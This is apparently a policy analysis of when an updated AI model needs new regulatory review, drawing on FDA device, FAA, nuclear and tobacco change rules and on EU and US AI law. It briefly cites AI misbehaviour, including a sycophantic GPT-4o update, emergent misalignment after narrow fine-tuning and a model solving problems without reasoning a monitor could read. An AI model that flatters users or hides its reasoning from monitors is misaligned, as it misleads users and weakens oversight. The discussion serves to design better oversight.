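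Test results have a limited role. A manufacturer that decided not to file must reconsider if a test gives an unexpected result. But if its analysis shows that a change could significantly affect safety, it must file even when every routine test goes well. Clearance by comparison relies much more on scores. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update scored well, but a reviewer who first considered what a new reward signal could do might have asked for more tests.

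For FDA, the amount of code changed matters little in deciding whether a new review is needed. A new company logo can affect many parts of a program without requiring review. A complete rewrite of the core algorithm may require one, even if the manufacturer claims the same performance. Retraining a neural network is more like rewriting the algorithm. FDA also says that unintended effects are less likely in software with clearly separated modules, and a neural network has few such divisions.

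### How FDA counts small changes together

A manufacturer that makes several changes at once has to assess each one separately and then all of them together. For changes made over time, FDA tells manufacturers to compare the current device with the version in their most recent 510(k), not with the previous update. An update that is too small to require a new application on its own can therefore require one when combined with earlier updates. That application should also describe earlier changes that didn't need one, if they concern features that a 510(k) would normally cover.

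This baseline stays fixed until the next clearance, when the newly cleared version replaces it. FDA clears that version by comparing it with a predicate, which may be the manufacturer's previous version. The fixed baseline therefore keeps unreviewed changes from adding up indefinitely, but changes can still accumulate over a series of reviews.

The manufacturer itself decides whether a change needs a new review. FDA inspectors can ask to see the records, but until they do, a wrong decision not to file may go unnoticed.

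### Approving changes in advance

In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the device law, now *§ 360e–4* of the U.S. Code, which lets FDA authorize a manufacturer's planned changes along with the device itself. The manufacturer describes the changes in a predetermined change control plan and, once FDA authorizes the plan, can make them without a new application. FDA may clear a plan through 510(k) only if the device is safe and effective without the changes and would remain substantially equivalent to its predicate.

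FDA's current guidance for AI-enabled devices is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which updates a version from December 2024. As FDA explained in the earlier version, a plan has three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** a limited number of specific changes, with the performance the manufacturer expects after each one.
- **Modification protocol:** the methods for developing, testing and releasing each change, including pass marks set in advance.
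- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol will control the risks.

Suppose a company sells software that finds collapsed lungs on X-rays and plans to retrain it for a new brand of scanner. The description would name the scanner and the expected accuracy. The protocol would specify the new training images, require tests on both old and new scanners, and set a minimum score for each. The impact assessment would explain that retraining could make the software worse on the old scanners and that repeating the old tests should reveal this.

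If the retrained model misses a pass mark, the company can't release it under the plan. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application. FDA warns that departing from the plan generally makes the device adulterated and misbranded, which lets the agency seek a court order or seize the product. Even software that retrains itself automatically can have a plan.

Section 515C also limits chains of predicates. Only the version that FDA cleared or approved before the planned changes may serve as a predicate, so a competitor can't cite a version updated under the manufacturer's plan.

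This limit in Section 515C delays planned changes from entering a chain of predicates, but does not keep them out. Suppose FDA clears version A with a plan, and the manufacturer makes three planned updates. It then adds an unplanned feature and applies for clearance of the result, version B. The manufacturer has to compare B with the original A. During that review, FDA wants to understand B's current performance, but does not intend to re-examine whether the planned updates were adequate. Once cleared, B can serve as a predicate, according to FDA, and B includes the three updates.

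Other countries may adopt similar plans. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalized a document on how regulators can do so, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. FDA offers less guidance on general-purpose systems, but its priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026 include drafting some on generative AI, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

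For frontier models, a plan would work best for narrow, repeated updates, such as retraining a misuse filter on newly discovered attacks. It would work badly for a new flagship model, because the developer can't list in advance what the model will be able to do.

### How often AI devices change

Going by reported updates, AI devices change much less often than frontier models. Wu and colleagues found that only six of 416 devices had reported retraining on new data. The median time between updates of any kind was 17 months, and the shortest was three and a half months. They estimated that 20 percent of devices had some kind of update within two years, while 1.4 percent had been retrained. Within seven years, about 35 percent had been updated.

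These figures undercount changes because Wu and colleagues could count only updates that appeared in FDA's clearance documents. If a manufacturer decided a change was minor, it would have kept the record in its own files. The data also end in July 2023, too soon for section 515C to have had much effect.

The public record often lacks detail as well. For 22 devices, the documents described a change to the model only in unspecific phrases such as "additional algorithmic enhancements". Of the six retrained devices, only three had documents that gave the amount of data the manufacturer had used.

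Wu and colleagues suggest that companies have a stronger economic incentive to add features they can advertise than to retrain a model, and that the costs of data and regulation also discourage retraining. Device regulators have therefore had little practice with frequent changes to a model's weights, the kind of change an AI regulator would see most.

### Aircraft and the changed product rule

An aircraft manufacturer needs a type certificate, which is a regulator's approval of a design, and can later amend it to cover a new variant. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses the changed product rule, 14 CFR 21.101, to decide which safety standards the variant must meet. By default, the changed parts and everything they affect must meet the standards in force when the manufacturer applies for the amendment. If the FAA finds that the change is not significant, the manufacturer can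 use older standards, in some cases those the original aircraft met.

The FAA must consider each change in the context of all earlier relevant design changes. A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer keeps its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its original certification no longer hold. A separate rule requires a new type certificate for the most extensive changes.

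The test of assumptions would be useful for AI. Suppose assessors accepted a model partly because a monitor could read its written reasoning. A later version that could solve the same problems without writing out its reasoning would invalidate that assumption, even if it scored the same on every safety test.

Even when the FAA finds that a change to an aircraft is significant, it may not review the whole aircraft against current standards. Parts that the change doesn't affect can keep the old standards. Affected parts can too, if meeting the current standards would add little safety or be impractical.

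### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA issued the first 737's type certificate in 1967 and approved the 737 MAX in March 2017 as an amendment to it. Boeing mounted the MAX's larger engines further forward and higher than those on the previous model. These engines tended to push the nose up in some steep maneuvers, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down.

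Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed maneuvers and limited each activation to about 0.6 degrees of tail movement. After flight tests, it extended the software to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and it could activate repeatedly. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and correct a malfunction, but left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

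Wrong sensor readings caused MCAS to repeatedly force the nose down on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing had tested how pilots responded to an unintended MCAS activation, but had not simulated the sensor failure that would cause one. That failure also set off several other cockpit alarms.

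In October 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from ten aviation authorities and NASA that examined the certification, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule. It found that the process worked for separate changes but did not adequately address cumulative effects, how systems work together, or human factors. Different groups had received information about MCAS in fragments, which made its full importance hard to see. The rule already required the FAA to consider earlier design changes, so requiring reviewers to consider cumulative effects offers little protection if no reviewer has all the information.

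Before the FAA let the MAX fly again in the US in November 2020, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to activate only once each time they detected a steep angle. Pilots also received new training.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, and requires the FAA to revise its approach so that reviewers evaluate how changes affect the whole aircraft. Safety assessments of significant changes must account for the combined effects of several failures and for realistic pilot reaction times.

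The Act barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern system for alerting the crew. The MAX 7 and MAX 10 were still awaiting approval as that date approached, so Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements. Pressure to keep a new version similar to its predecessor can therefore persist even after a major disaster, partly because airlines save on training when pilots can move easily between the two versions.

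### Nuclear plants

The operator of a US nuclear plant can change the plant or its procedures without prior approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) if the change passes a test in the agency's regulations (10 CFR 50.59). The test compares the change with the plant's final safety analysis report, which describes the plant, the accidents it could have, and the calculations showing that it would withstand them.

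The operator needs a license amendment if the change would alter the technical specifications, which are operating limits written into the license, or would do any of the following:

- more than minimally increase the frequency or consequences of an accident that the report has evaluated
- more than minimally increase the likelihood or consequences of a malfunction in safety equipment
- create the possibility of a different type of accident, or of a malfunction with a different result
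- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material
- depart from the method of calculation that the report used.

The condition on different types of accident resembles FDA's rule on different questions of safety. The condition on methods is less familiar. It stops an operator from making a change look safe by switching to a more favorable calculation. A similar condition would be valuable for AI, because a developer can make a new version look safe by changing its benchmark, prompts or scoring.

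The comparison is rolling, because the baseline is the report as updated, including the effects of earlier changes that the operator made under the same rule. NEI 96-07, industry guidance that the NRC has endorsed, partly limits the resulting drift. Under it, an increase in an accident's radiation dose counts as minimal only if it uses up no more than 10 percent of the remaining gap between the current estimate and the regulatory limit. Because each increase leaves a smaller gap for the next, ten could use up at most 65 percent of the original gap (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and no number of them could reach the limit. Separate guideline values often stop the increase sooner.

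The guidance is looser about frequency. Operators mostly rely on engineering judgment, but where they can calculate a frequency, an increase of up to 10 percent can count as minimal. Ten such increases in a row would multiply the frequency by about 2.6.

The operator has to write down why each evaluated change needs no amendment, keep the record until the license ends, and send the NRC a summary at least every two years.

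The San Onofre plant in California shows how the test can fail. Its operator installed new steam generators in 2010 and 2011. It obtained amendments for some related changes, but used 50.59 to replace the generators without NRC approval of the whole design. In January 2012 a tube leaked, and inspectors found premature wear in thousands of others. The manufacturer's computer model had underestimated the speed of the steam, so it did not predict the vibration that wore down the tubes. Better documentation of the change would not have removed this flaw, because the documents relied on the model. The operator permanently closed the plant in 2013.

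This rule has also been hard to apply to software. Plants install duplicate equipment in case one unit fails, but a single software fault can disable all the copies. The NRC had to issue further guidance in 2018 on when operators could install digital equipment without an amendment. Copies of an AI model have the same weakness, since a second copy that checks the first may make the same mistake.

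### What these rules need and what AI developers have

All these rules rely on a documented baseline, a model of how the product could fail, and someone accountable for deciding that a change is minor, all of which exist to some degree for frontier AI.

To keep a baseline for judging later changes, developers can save a version's weights, prompts and software exactly, and system cards record many of its test results. A nuclear safety report also states the limits and assumptions on which the plant's safety depends. Few system cards do this systematically for a model. Anthropic's risk reports and the Model Reports that the EU's Code of Practice requires come closer, because they have to explain why the risks are acceptable.

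**Model of failure.** The largest gap is in predicting how a system can fail. For misuse, experts can break an attack into steps and test how much a model helps with each. But no theory reliably predicts how a given change to training will alter a model's own propensities. Researchers found features linked to emergent misalignment only after they had seen the effect. An AI developer therefore can't show by analysis that a change creates no new type of accident, which a nuclear operator has to do. The developer can only search for new types of accident, and may miss some.

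Anthropic names the officials responsible for its risk assessments, and the European Commission can fine AI developers. But outsiders rarely see a developer's decision that a change was too small to assess. A nuclear plant operator that evaluates a change and correctly decides it needs no approval must still keep its written reasons and report the change to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

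## What size of change makes an AI model new under the law?

Nuclear operators compare each change with a safety report, and device makers compare each update with the last version FDA cleared. AI law is less settled. A legislature can treat a heavily modified model as a new one with its own legal requirements, or as the same model that the developer must reassess. The EU does some of both, while the US states that regulate frontier models require a new public report. None of these laws sets a numerical threshold for how much a developer can change its own model before it has to act.

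### A developer's own updates in the EU

The AI Act places duties on each general-purpose model, so it matters when a changed model counts as a new one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run that builds its general abilities. It remains the same model whatever the developer does to it afterward, before or after release. The Commission chose this broad definition because techniques such as distillation, quantization and merging sets of weights make it hard to specify a later point at which a new model begins.

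Suppose a developer builds versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 from one pre-training run. The Commission considers all three the same model, even if the last update took more computation than the original. If the developer then repeats the pre-training run with slightly different data, the Commission considers the result a new model, even if users can't tell the two apart. The size of the change doesn't matter in either case. An earlier draft would have let a developer's own modification create a new model, but under the final text it never does, according to the law firm Orrick's summary of the changes, *EU Commission* (2025).

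The developer has to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions. Renaming an update doesn't remove those duties. But a model enters the market only once, so whether a later update needs a full assessment depends mostly on the Code of Practice.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives 2026 dates for the guidelines, which might indicate a revision, but it reports the same computation threshold as the 2025 text.

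### When another company changes the model

A different company that modifies the model can become legally responsible for the result, as its "provider". The Commission says this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

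The guidelines include a common formula for estimating training computation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of arithmetic operations, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A developer that trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore uses:

C ≈ 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations

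The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is among the most advanced, so this one has the heavier duties for systemic risk. A third of its training computation is 8 × 10²⁴ operations. Different changes to it would have these results:

| Change | Operations | Share of original | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another company fine-tunes it on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ | About one seven-millionth | No new provider |
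| Another company gives it a web browser and more time to think | None in training | 0% | No new provider |
| Another company trains it on 5 trillion more tokens | 6 × 10²⁴ | 25% | No new provider |
| Another company trains it on 8 trillion more tokens | 9.6 × 10²⁴ | 40% | That company becomes a provider |
| The original developer trains it on 8 trillion more tokens | 9.6 × 10²⁴ | 40% | Same model, same provider |

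The first row has the same number of examples as the insecure-code experiment that produced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. A change of that size would be more than two million times too small to meet the rule's threshold.

A company that can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute has to use a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, as the threshold instead. Training the model on 5 trillion more tokens would then make the company a provider, although it would not be one if it knew the true figure. A developer that keeps its training figures secret can therefore make the rule stricter for companies that build on its model.

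The threshold is also less precise than it looks, because estimates only have to be accurate to within 30 percent. A company might report 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations for a change and 2.4 × 10²⁵ for the original model, a ratio of just under a third. If the first estimate were 30 percent too low and the second 30 percent too high, the true ratio would be about 60 percent.

The guidelines also don't explain how to treat a series of modifications. If each company in a chain modified a model using just under a third as much computation as had gone into the version it received, three companies could raise the total to about 2.4 times the original (1.33³) without any of them becoming a provider. This is another example of rolling comparison, based on computation instead of test scores.

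Anyone who becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model by modifying it only has to document the modification and the data used for it. If the original model had systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and assess and mitigate the model's risks. The Commission says in its *General FAQ* that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

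### "Substantial modification" of high-risk systems

The AI Act does define "substantial modification", in Article 3(23), but the definition applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and not to general-purpose models. A change made after release is substantial if it meets two conditions:

- the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements
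- it affects the system's compliance with those requirements, or alters the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed.

A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment. A system that keeps learning in use does not need one for changes that its provider determined in advance and documented. This exemption resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plans.

According to Mayer Brown, these rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as employment and education, and from August 2, 2028 to AI safety components in regulated products. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reports that in June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

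In one of CERRE's examples, a vendor sells a high-risk recruiting tool built on a general-purpose model, then replaces that model with a newer version, which significantly affects the tool's accuracy. This may be a substantial modification under the Act, depending on whether the original assessment anticipated the change. An update that the model's developer considers minor could therefore oblige other companies to reassess their products.

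In another example, a hospital uses software from several vendors. One program scores patients' risk before surgery, a second uses the score to suggest doses of anesthetic, and a third uses it to set the threshold for alarms on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its program under a plan declared in advance, and its scores improve for elderly patients. But the other two programs now receive scores outside the range on which their makers validated them. Patients may be less safe even though nobody has substantially modified any one system.

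Pacchiardi and colleagues considered whether the definition could be adapted for general-purpose models. They saw little use in the condition about intended purpose, because such models don't have one, or in the condition about compliance, because it doesn't help decide when a model is new. CERRE adds that general-purpose systems usually lack an initial assessment to compare against. That objection is weaker for models with systemic risk, because developers who follow the Code have to write a Model Report for them.

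The exemption for planned changes looked more promising. A developer might allow for a certain amount of fine-tuning and show beforehand that the model would still meet its requirements. This would require a bound on how much the fine-tuning could change the model's behavior. Pacchiardi and colleagues knew of no technique that provides one and were "sceptical that these could be developed in the near future", because deep learning generally gives no guarantee about how a model will change before anyone has seen the new data. Emergent misalignment supports their doubt, since any bound loose enough to allow for it would be of little use.

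### Reopening a Model Report

For most updates by the original developer, the rule that matters is Measure 7.6 of the EU's Code of Practice. A Model Report has to list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting the model's risks would no longer hold. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code gives these examples:

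- one of the listed conditions has occurred
- the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially, or will, for example through more training, new tools or more computation per answer
- people are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways
- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one
- new developments suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate, or much better tests have become available.

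Several of these can apply even when the developer has changed nothing. For example, a new attack method could show that earlier tests of a model's safeguards were too easy. Device law has no close equivalent, because FDA's rules on when to file a new 510(k) start from a change to the device.

A developer that makes the change deliberately must finish both the updated report and a new full assessment before releasing it. In other cases, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish them. The AI Office normally receives the updated report within five business days of its completion, so it may not see the report until after the new version is public.

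In the new assessment, the developer can reuse any parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". This is a second form of comparison, without the conditions that Appendix 2 sets for similarly safe models. For example, a developer that adds a web browser might rerun its tests for cyberattacks and keep its old results on how readily the model gives dangerous answers from memory. Reuse may prove more important than the Appendix 2 route, which compares one model with another. If versions 5 and 5.1 are legally the same model, it is unclear whether either can serve as the reference for the other.

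The six-monthly updates for a developer's most capable models also require a new full assessment and a log of changes. A developer can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances are unchanged, if it qualifies as a similarly safe model, or if it is about to be superseded.

Between full assessments, the developer runs quicker tests at trigger points that it chooses and justifies in its safety framework. It can define these points by time, training computation, stage of development, user access, computation per answer or affordances. Poor results can lead to a full assessment. Testing at these points partly avoids the circularity in OpenAI's rule on unexpected gains in capability.

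The Code does not define "materially", and the developer makes the first judgment. The Code also does not specify a baseline for measuring the change. The most natural reading is that the developer compares the current model with the one described in its last justification, so several small updates count together. Each new report would then reset the baseline, as under FDA's rule for devices.

### State laws in the US

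California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains. That threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, so the law would not cover the model in the example above.

California adds the computation used in the original training run to that used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. If a developer spends 9 × 10²⁵ operations on pre-training and later adds 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, and the update brings the model under the law. A company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model is probably not covered, because the definition of a frontier developer depends on the computing power the company itself has used.

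The running total only determines whether the law covers a model. If it is covered, the developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of one. The law gives no figure for how large a modification must be to count as substantial. Instead, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide this. The state has in effect made each large developer's own criteria part of the law. The criteria are at least public, but two developers could make the same change and only one would have to report it.

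New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law follow California's approach. Illinois adopted substantially the same core requirements as the other two states, including transparency reports for new or modified frontier models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Clark Hill, another law firm, describes the Illinois trigger as a "new or substantially modified frontier model" and puts the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. New York and Illinois probably add up computation as California does, since their legislatures drew on the same template.

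Neither law is in effect yet. New York's law and most provisions of the Illinois law take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Wilson Sonsini. The Illinois requirement to publish a safety framework takes effect in 2028.

Of the three states, only Illinois requires large developers to hire independent auditors to assess their compliance. If the auditors examine decisions not to file a report, they could provide an outside check, which California lacks, on how developers interpret "substantially modified." None of the three states requires a regulator to approve a modified model before release, so a developer that substantially modifies a model only has to publish a document.

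New York's legislature originally passed a broader definition that also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's. The broader definition addressed a weakness in counting computation, because a developer can distill much of a model's ability into another that takes less computation to train.

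### Federal review before release

The federal government has a 2026 framework for reviewing frontier models before release, but it does not appear to have published a definition of a new model, a threshold for changes, or a rule on whether developers must resubmit updated versions of models it has already reviewed. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an update such as GPT-5.1 would need another review.

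The nearest public precedent is a pair of agreements from August 2024, in which OpenAI and Anthropic gave the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to "major new models" before and after release. The word "major" suggests that small updates did not need advance testing, though the institute could have examined them after release. The institute announced the agreements without publishing their full text, and the 2026 framework may work differently.

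### Comparing the kinds of trigger

The laws and the developers' own frameworks use several kinds of trigger, each of which a developer could exploit:

| Trigger | What it misses | How a developer could game it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Small but harmful fine-tuning, new instructions, new tools | Split the training into stages, distill from a stronger model, or report a low estimate | Very low, since the developer already has the records |
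| Measured capability | Changes in propensities and safeguards | Test with poor prompts, few attempts or benchmarks that are already saturated | Moderate for automated tests, high for trials with people |
| Behavioral distance | Any behavior the test questions don't cover | Choose questions on which the versions are likely to agree, or train on them | Moderate, but the old version has to stay available |
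| New affordances | Changes made through training or instructions | Extend access in small steps, or leave customers to add the tools | Low to detect, but frequent changes could cause many assessments |
| Elapsed time | Sudden changes soon after a review | Make a major change just after a review, or replace models before one is due | Predictable, but partly wasted on unchanged models |
| Incidents | Harm that nobody notices or traces to the model | Monitor less, or attribute the harm to users | Low until an incident, then high and urgent |

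Training computation is the easiest trigger to check and the least informative about safety. The Commission reasonably expects that a modification using a third of the original computation will change a model significantly, but smaller modifications aren't necessarily safe. The EU's counting rules also leave a gap for distillation, in which a new model imitates a stronger one. A developer has to count the computation it uses to generate private training data, but not the computation used to train the stronger model.

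Pacchiardi and colleagues looked for better proxies, meaning easy measurements that might predict a change in behavior. They considered money, computation, the amount and variety of data, and the strength of the alteration, such as how many digits a developer removes from the weights. None works equally well for every method. Some fine-tuning methods, for example, adjust only a small set of added weights and cost much less than retraining the whole model. The direction of the change also matters, because adding a skill to a model is much harder than removing one.

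One proposal is to find out by experiment which proxies work. Researchers would take one method, such as rounding weights, apply it at 8, 6 and 4 bits to several models, and measure how much each model's capability profile changed. If the number of bits predicted the change well, a regulator could set its threshold in bits and spare developers the full comparison. This seems practical for rounding but is less promising for fine-tuning, because the same training can have different effects in different runs.

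Capability tests and behavioral distance measure the model itself, so they are better evidence than any proxy, but both need a threshold. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one. A capability threshold is easier to justify than a distance threshold because assessors can tie it to a particular harm, for example by setting it at the skill needed to carry out a cyberattack. Distance is more useful for deciding which versions to examine more closely.

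New affordances, such as tools, are a good trigger because the developer always knows when it has connected a tool, and the effect can be large, as it was for Grok 4. Some definitions leave them out. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat tools and better prompting as changes to the surrounding system, not to the model, and the one-third rule counts only training. The Code is safer because it lists new tools and extra computation per answer among the grounds for updating a report.

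With a time limit, nobody has to judge whether a change was significant. The limit also prompts developers to retest against attacks that didn't exist when they released the model. Anthropic found a three-month interval too short, but a developer with a six-month limit could release one or two further versions between reviews. Exempting unchanged models weakens the Code's limit, because those models are as exposed to new attacks as any others.

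Two failures from 2025 would not have set off most of these triggers. The faulty change to Grok's instructions in July used no training computation, and OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update almost certainly used far less than a third of the computation that trained the original model. Neither mainly involved a new tool or a large gain in capability. A test of behavioral distance could have caught the Grok change if testers had run the model with the same instructions as the public version, but it would have caught the GPT-4o update only if some of the test questions were likely to draw flattery. An incident trigger would have worked in both cases, but only after the harm had begun.

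A reviewer with the developer's change log could have identified both cases before anyone ran a test, because one involved a new reward signal and the other involved altered instructions. Measure 7.6 covers such changes only if the developer already expects them to affect the model's propensities materially.

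## What happens to models already on the market when new rules begin?

Legislatures usually exempt products that were on sale before new rules required an assessment, or give them easier terms. This is called grandfathering. The exemption can let an old product stay on sale, and it can also let companies use that product as the reference for new ones. The second effect matters more for clearance by comparison. Old products gradually leave the market as they wear out or lose customers, but new products can still trace their clearance back to one that nobody sells anymore. If nobody ever assessed that old product, every product cleared against it may share its flaws.

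### Devices sold before 1976

When the Medical Device Amendments became law on May 28, 1976, Congress let existing devices stay on sale. It also let new devices skip premarket approval if they were substantially equivalent to an existing device, called a predicate. The Supreme Court gave two reasons for this second rule in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). Without the rule, letting old devices stay on sale would have unfairly given their makers the market to themselves while competitors went through premarket approval. Improvements to existing devices would also have reached patients slowly.

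The first predicates were all pre-1976 devices, because there was nothing else to match. Zargar and Carr studied surgical meshes that FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015 and found that most descended from six of those devices.

Congress meant the exemption for high-risk devices to be temporary. In 1990 it told FDA to either reclassify the remaining old Class III device types or require full applications for them, but FDA took decades to finish. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that FDA had cleared 228 Class III devices through 510(k) in the five fiscal years through 2007.

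Silicone breast implants had been on sale since the 1960s. FDA demanded full applications in 1991, found that the manufacturers' evidence did not establish safety, and in 1992 restricted the implants mostly to clinical studies. It approved two companies' implants in 2006, 30 years after the Amendments. FDA did not demand full applications for automated external defibrillators, which treat cardiac arrest, until 2015. By then it had received about 72,000 failure reports in under ten years. It let the defibrillators stay on sale while their makers applied, because removing them would have led to deaths.

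### Tobacco products sold in February 2007

Congress used substantial equivalence again in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009. Tobacco products on sale in the US on February 15, 2007 can stay on sale without review. A manufacturer can sell a newer product if FDA finds that it has the same characteristics as one of those older products, or that its differences do not raise "different questions of public health".

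Nobody had judged the 2007 cigarettes to be acceptably safe, and they weren't. Comparing new cigarettes with them can at most stop cigarettes from becoming more harmful.

The law let manufacturers keep selling products introduced between February 2007 and March 2011 until FDA ruled against them, provided they applied by March 22, 2011. FDA received more than 3,000 applications under this rule. By June 2013 it had received nearly 3,800 applications of all kinds and decided six, allowing two products and refusing four. In 2015 it ordered R.J. Reynolds to stop selling four cigarettes, including Camel Crush Bold, because the company had not shown that changes such as more menthol or higher levels of harmful substances were unimportant. In 2018 FDA announced that it would stop reviewing about 1,500 of the remaining products, which it considered less likely to raise new questions, in effect allowing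 them to stay on the market permanently.

The fixed date affected e-cigarettes very differently, because hardly any had been on sale in the US in February 2007. When FDA began regulating them in 2016, most had no earlier product to match and needed a full application. Companies applied for more than six million products by September 2020, and FDA rejected the great majority.

Tobacco law also allows chains, in which a product that FDA has found equivalent can be the predicate for another. But under a 2021 rule, FDA can ask the manufacturer to compare its new product with the 2007 product at the start of the chain, which gives the agency a fixed baseline.

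### The transition in the EU AI Act

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025. Under Article 111(3), developers of models already on the EU market have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus of 2026 postponed several other parts of the Act but did not change this deadline. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaces the second paragraph of Article 111 and adds a fourth, but leaves the third unchanged. The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* also shows the third paragraph unchanged.

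The amended paragraph covers high-risk AI systems. If a company has sold at least one unit of a system before the new duties begin, it can keep selling that type of system without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

A high-risk system can keep its exemption indefinitely unless its design changes significantly, whereas a general-purpose model loses its exemption on a fixed date. Article 111(3), which sets that date, has no rule for changes made before it.

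| Rule | Cut-off date | Can older products stay on sale? | Can they be references? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US devices | May 28, 1976 | Yes, though FDA can demand full applications for Class III types | Yes, unless FDA has demanded full applications |
| US tobacco | February 15, 2007 | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Yes, but they must comply by August 2, 2027 | The Act has no comparison route |
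| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 | Yes, until the design changes significantly | The Act has no comparison route |
| EU Code of Practice | July 10, 2025 | Not covered | Yes, with no end date |

### Does an update end the transition?

An update by the original developer doesn't end the transition period unless it involves a new pre-training run, because the European Commission treats everything built on one run as the same model. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025) cautiously drew this conclusion from the Commission's guidelines. The Commission has since confirmed in its answers to common questions that the transition may still cover "a 'release' happening now".

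A developer could therefore take a model it first sold in June 2025, improve it greatly through post-training, and release it under a new name in early 2027 without yet having to assess its systemic risks under the Act. The exemption is generous because post-training has produced some of the largest recent gains in capability.

The rule is stricter for other companies. If one of them modifies an old model using more than a third of the original training computation, it has to comply immediately, according to Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission*. Clifford Chance agrees but expects difficulties in applying the rule.

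Outsiders often can't tell which models the transition covers. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, five days after the duties began. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticized the company for not publishing a meaningful summary of the training data despite a "clear obligation". But if OpenAI had built GPT-5 from the same pre-training run as a model already on the market, it had until 2027 to publish the summary. The European Commission acknowledges that determining whether a model is covered may require technical details that are not public.

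Version numbers are also a poor guide to whether a model is new. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) describes the model as "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model," although its name suggests a small update to GPT-5. The summary gives December 11, 2025 as the date it entered the EU market, so the transition shouldn't cover it. OpenAI dated the first version of this summary July 30, 2026, more than seven months after the release and three days before the Commission could impose fines. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) also describes that model as new.

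AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. One summary could cover both models if OpenAI built Sol on Luna, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it had.

### The Code's exemption for older reference models

The transition in Article 111 gives developers more time, but doesn't make any model a reference for another. Appendix 2.1 of the Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) lets some older models serve as references. It waives the full assessment that a reference model normally needs, and the report to the AI Office, for a model "placed on the market before the publication of this Chapter", which was on July 10, 2025. The other two conditions still apply: the developer must understand the model well enough, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks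 are unacceptable.

These conditions are weak protection against an untested model. The Code assumes that developers understand their own models, but a developer that has barely tested a model is unlikely to have found grounds for concern.

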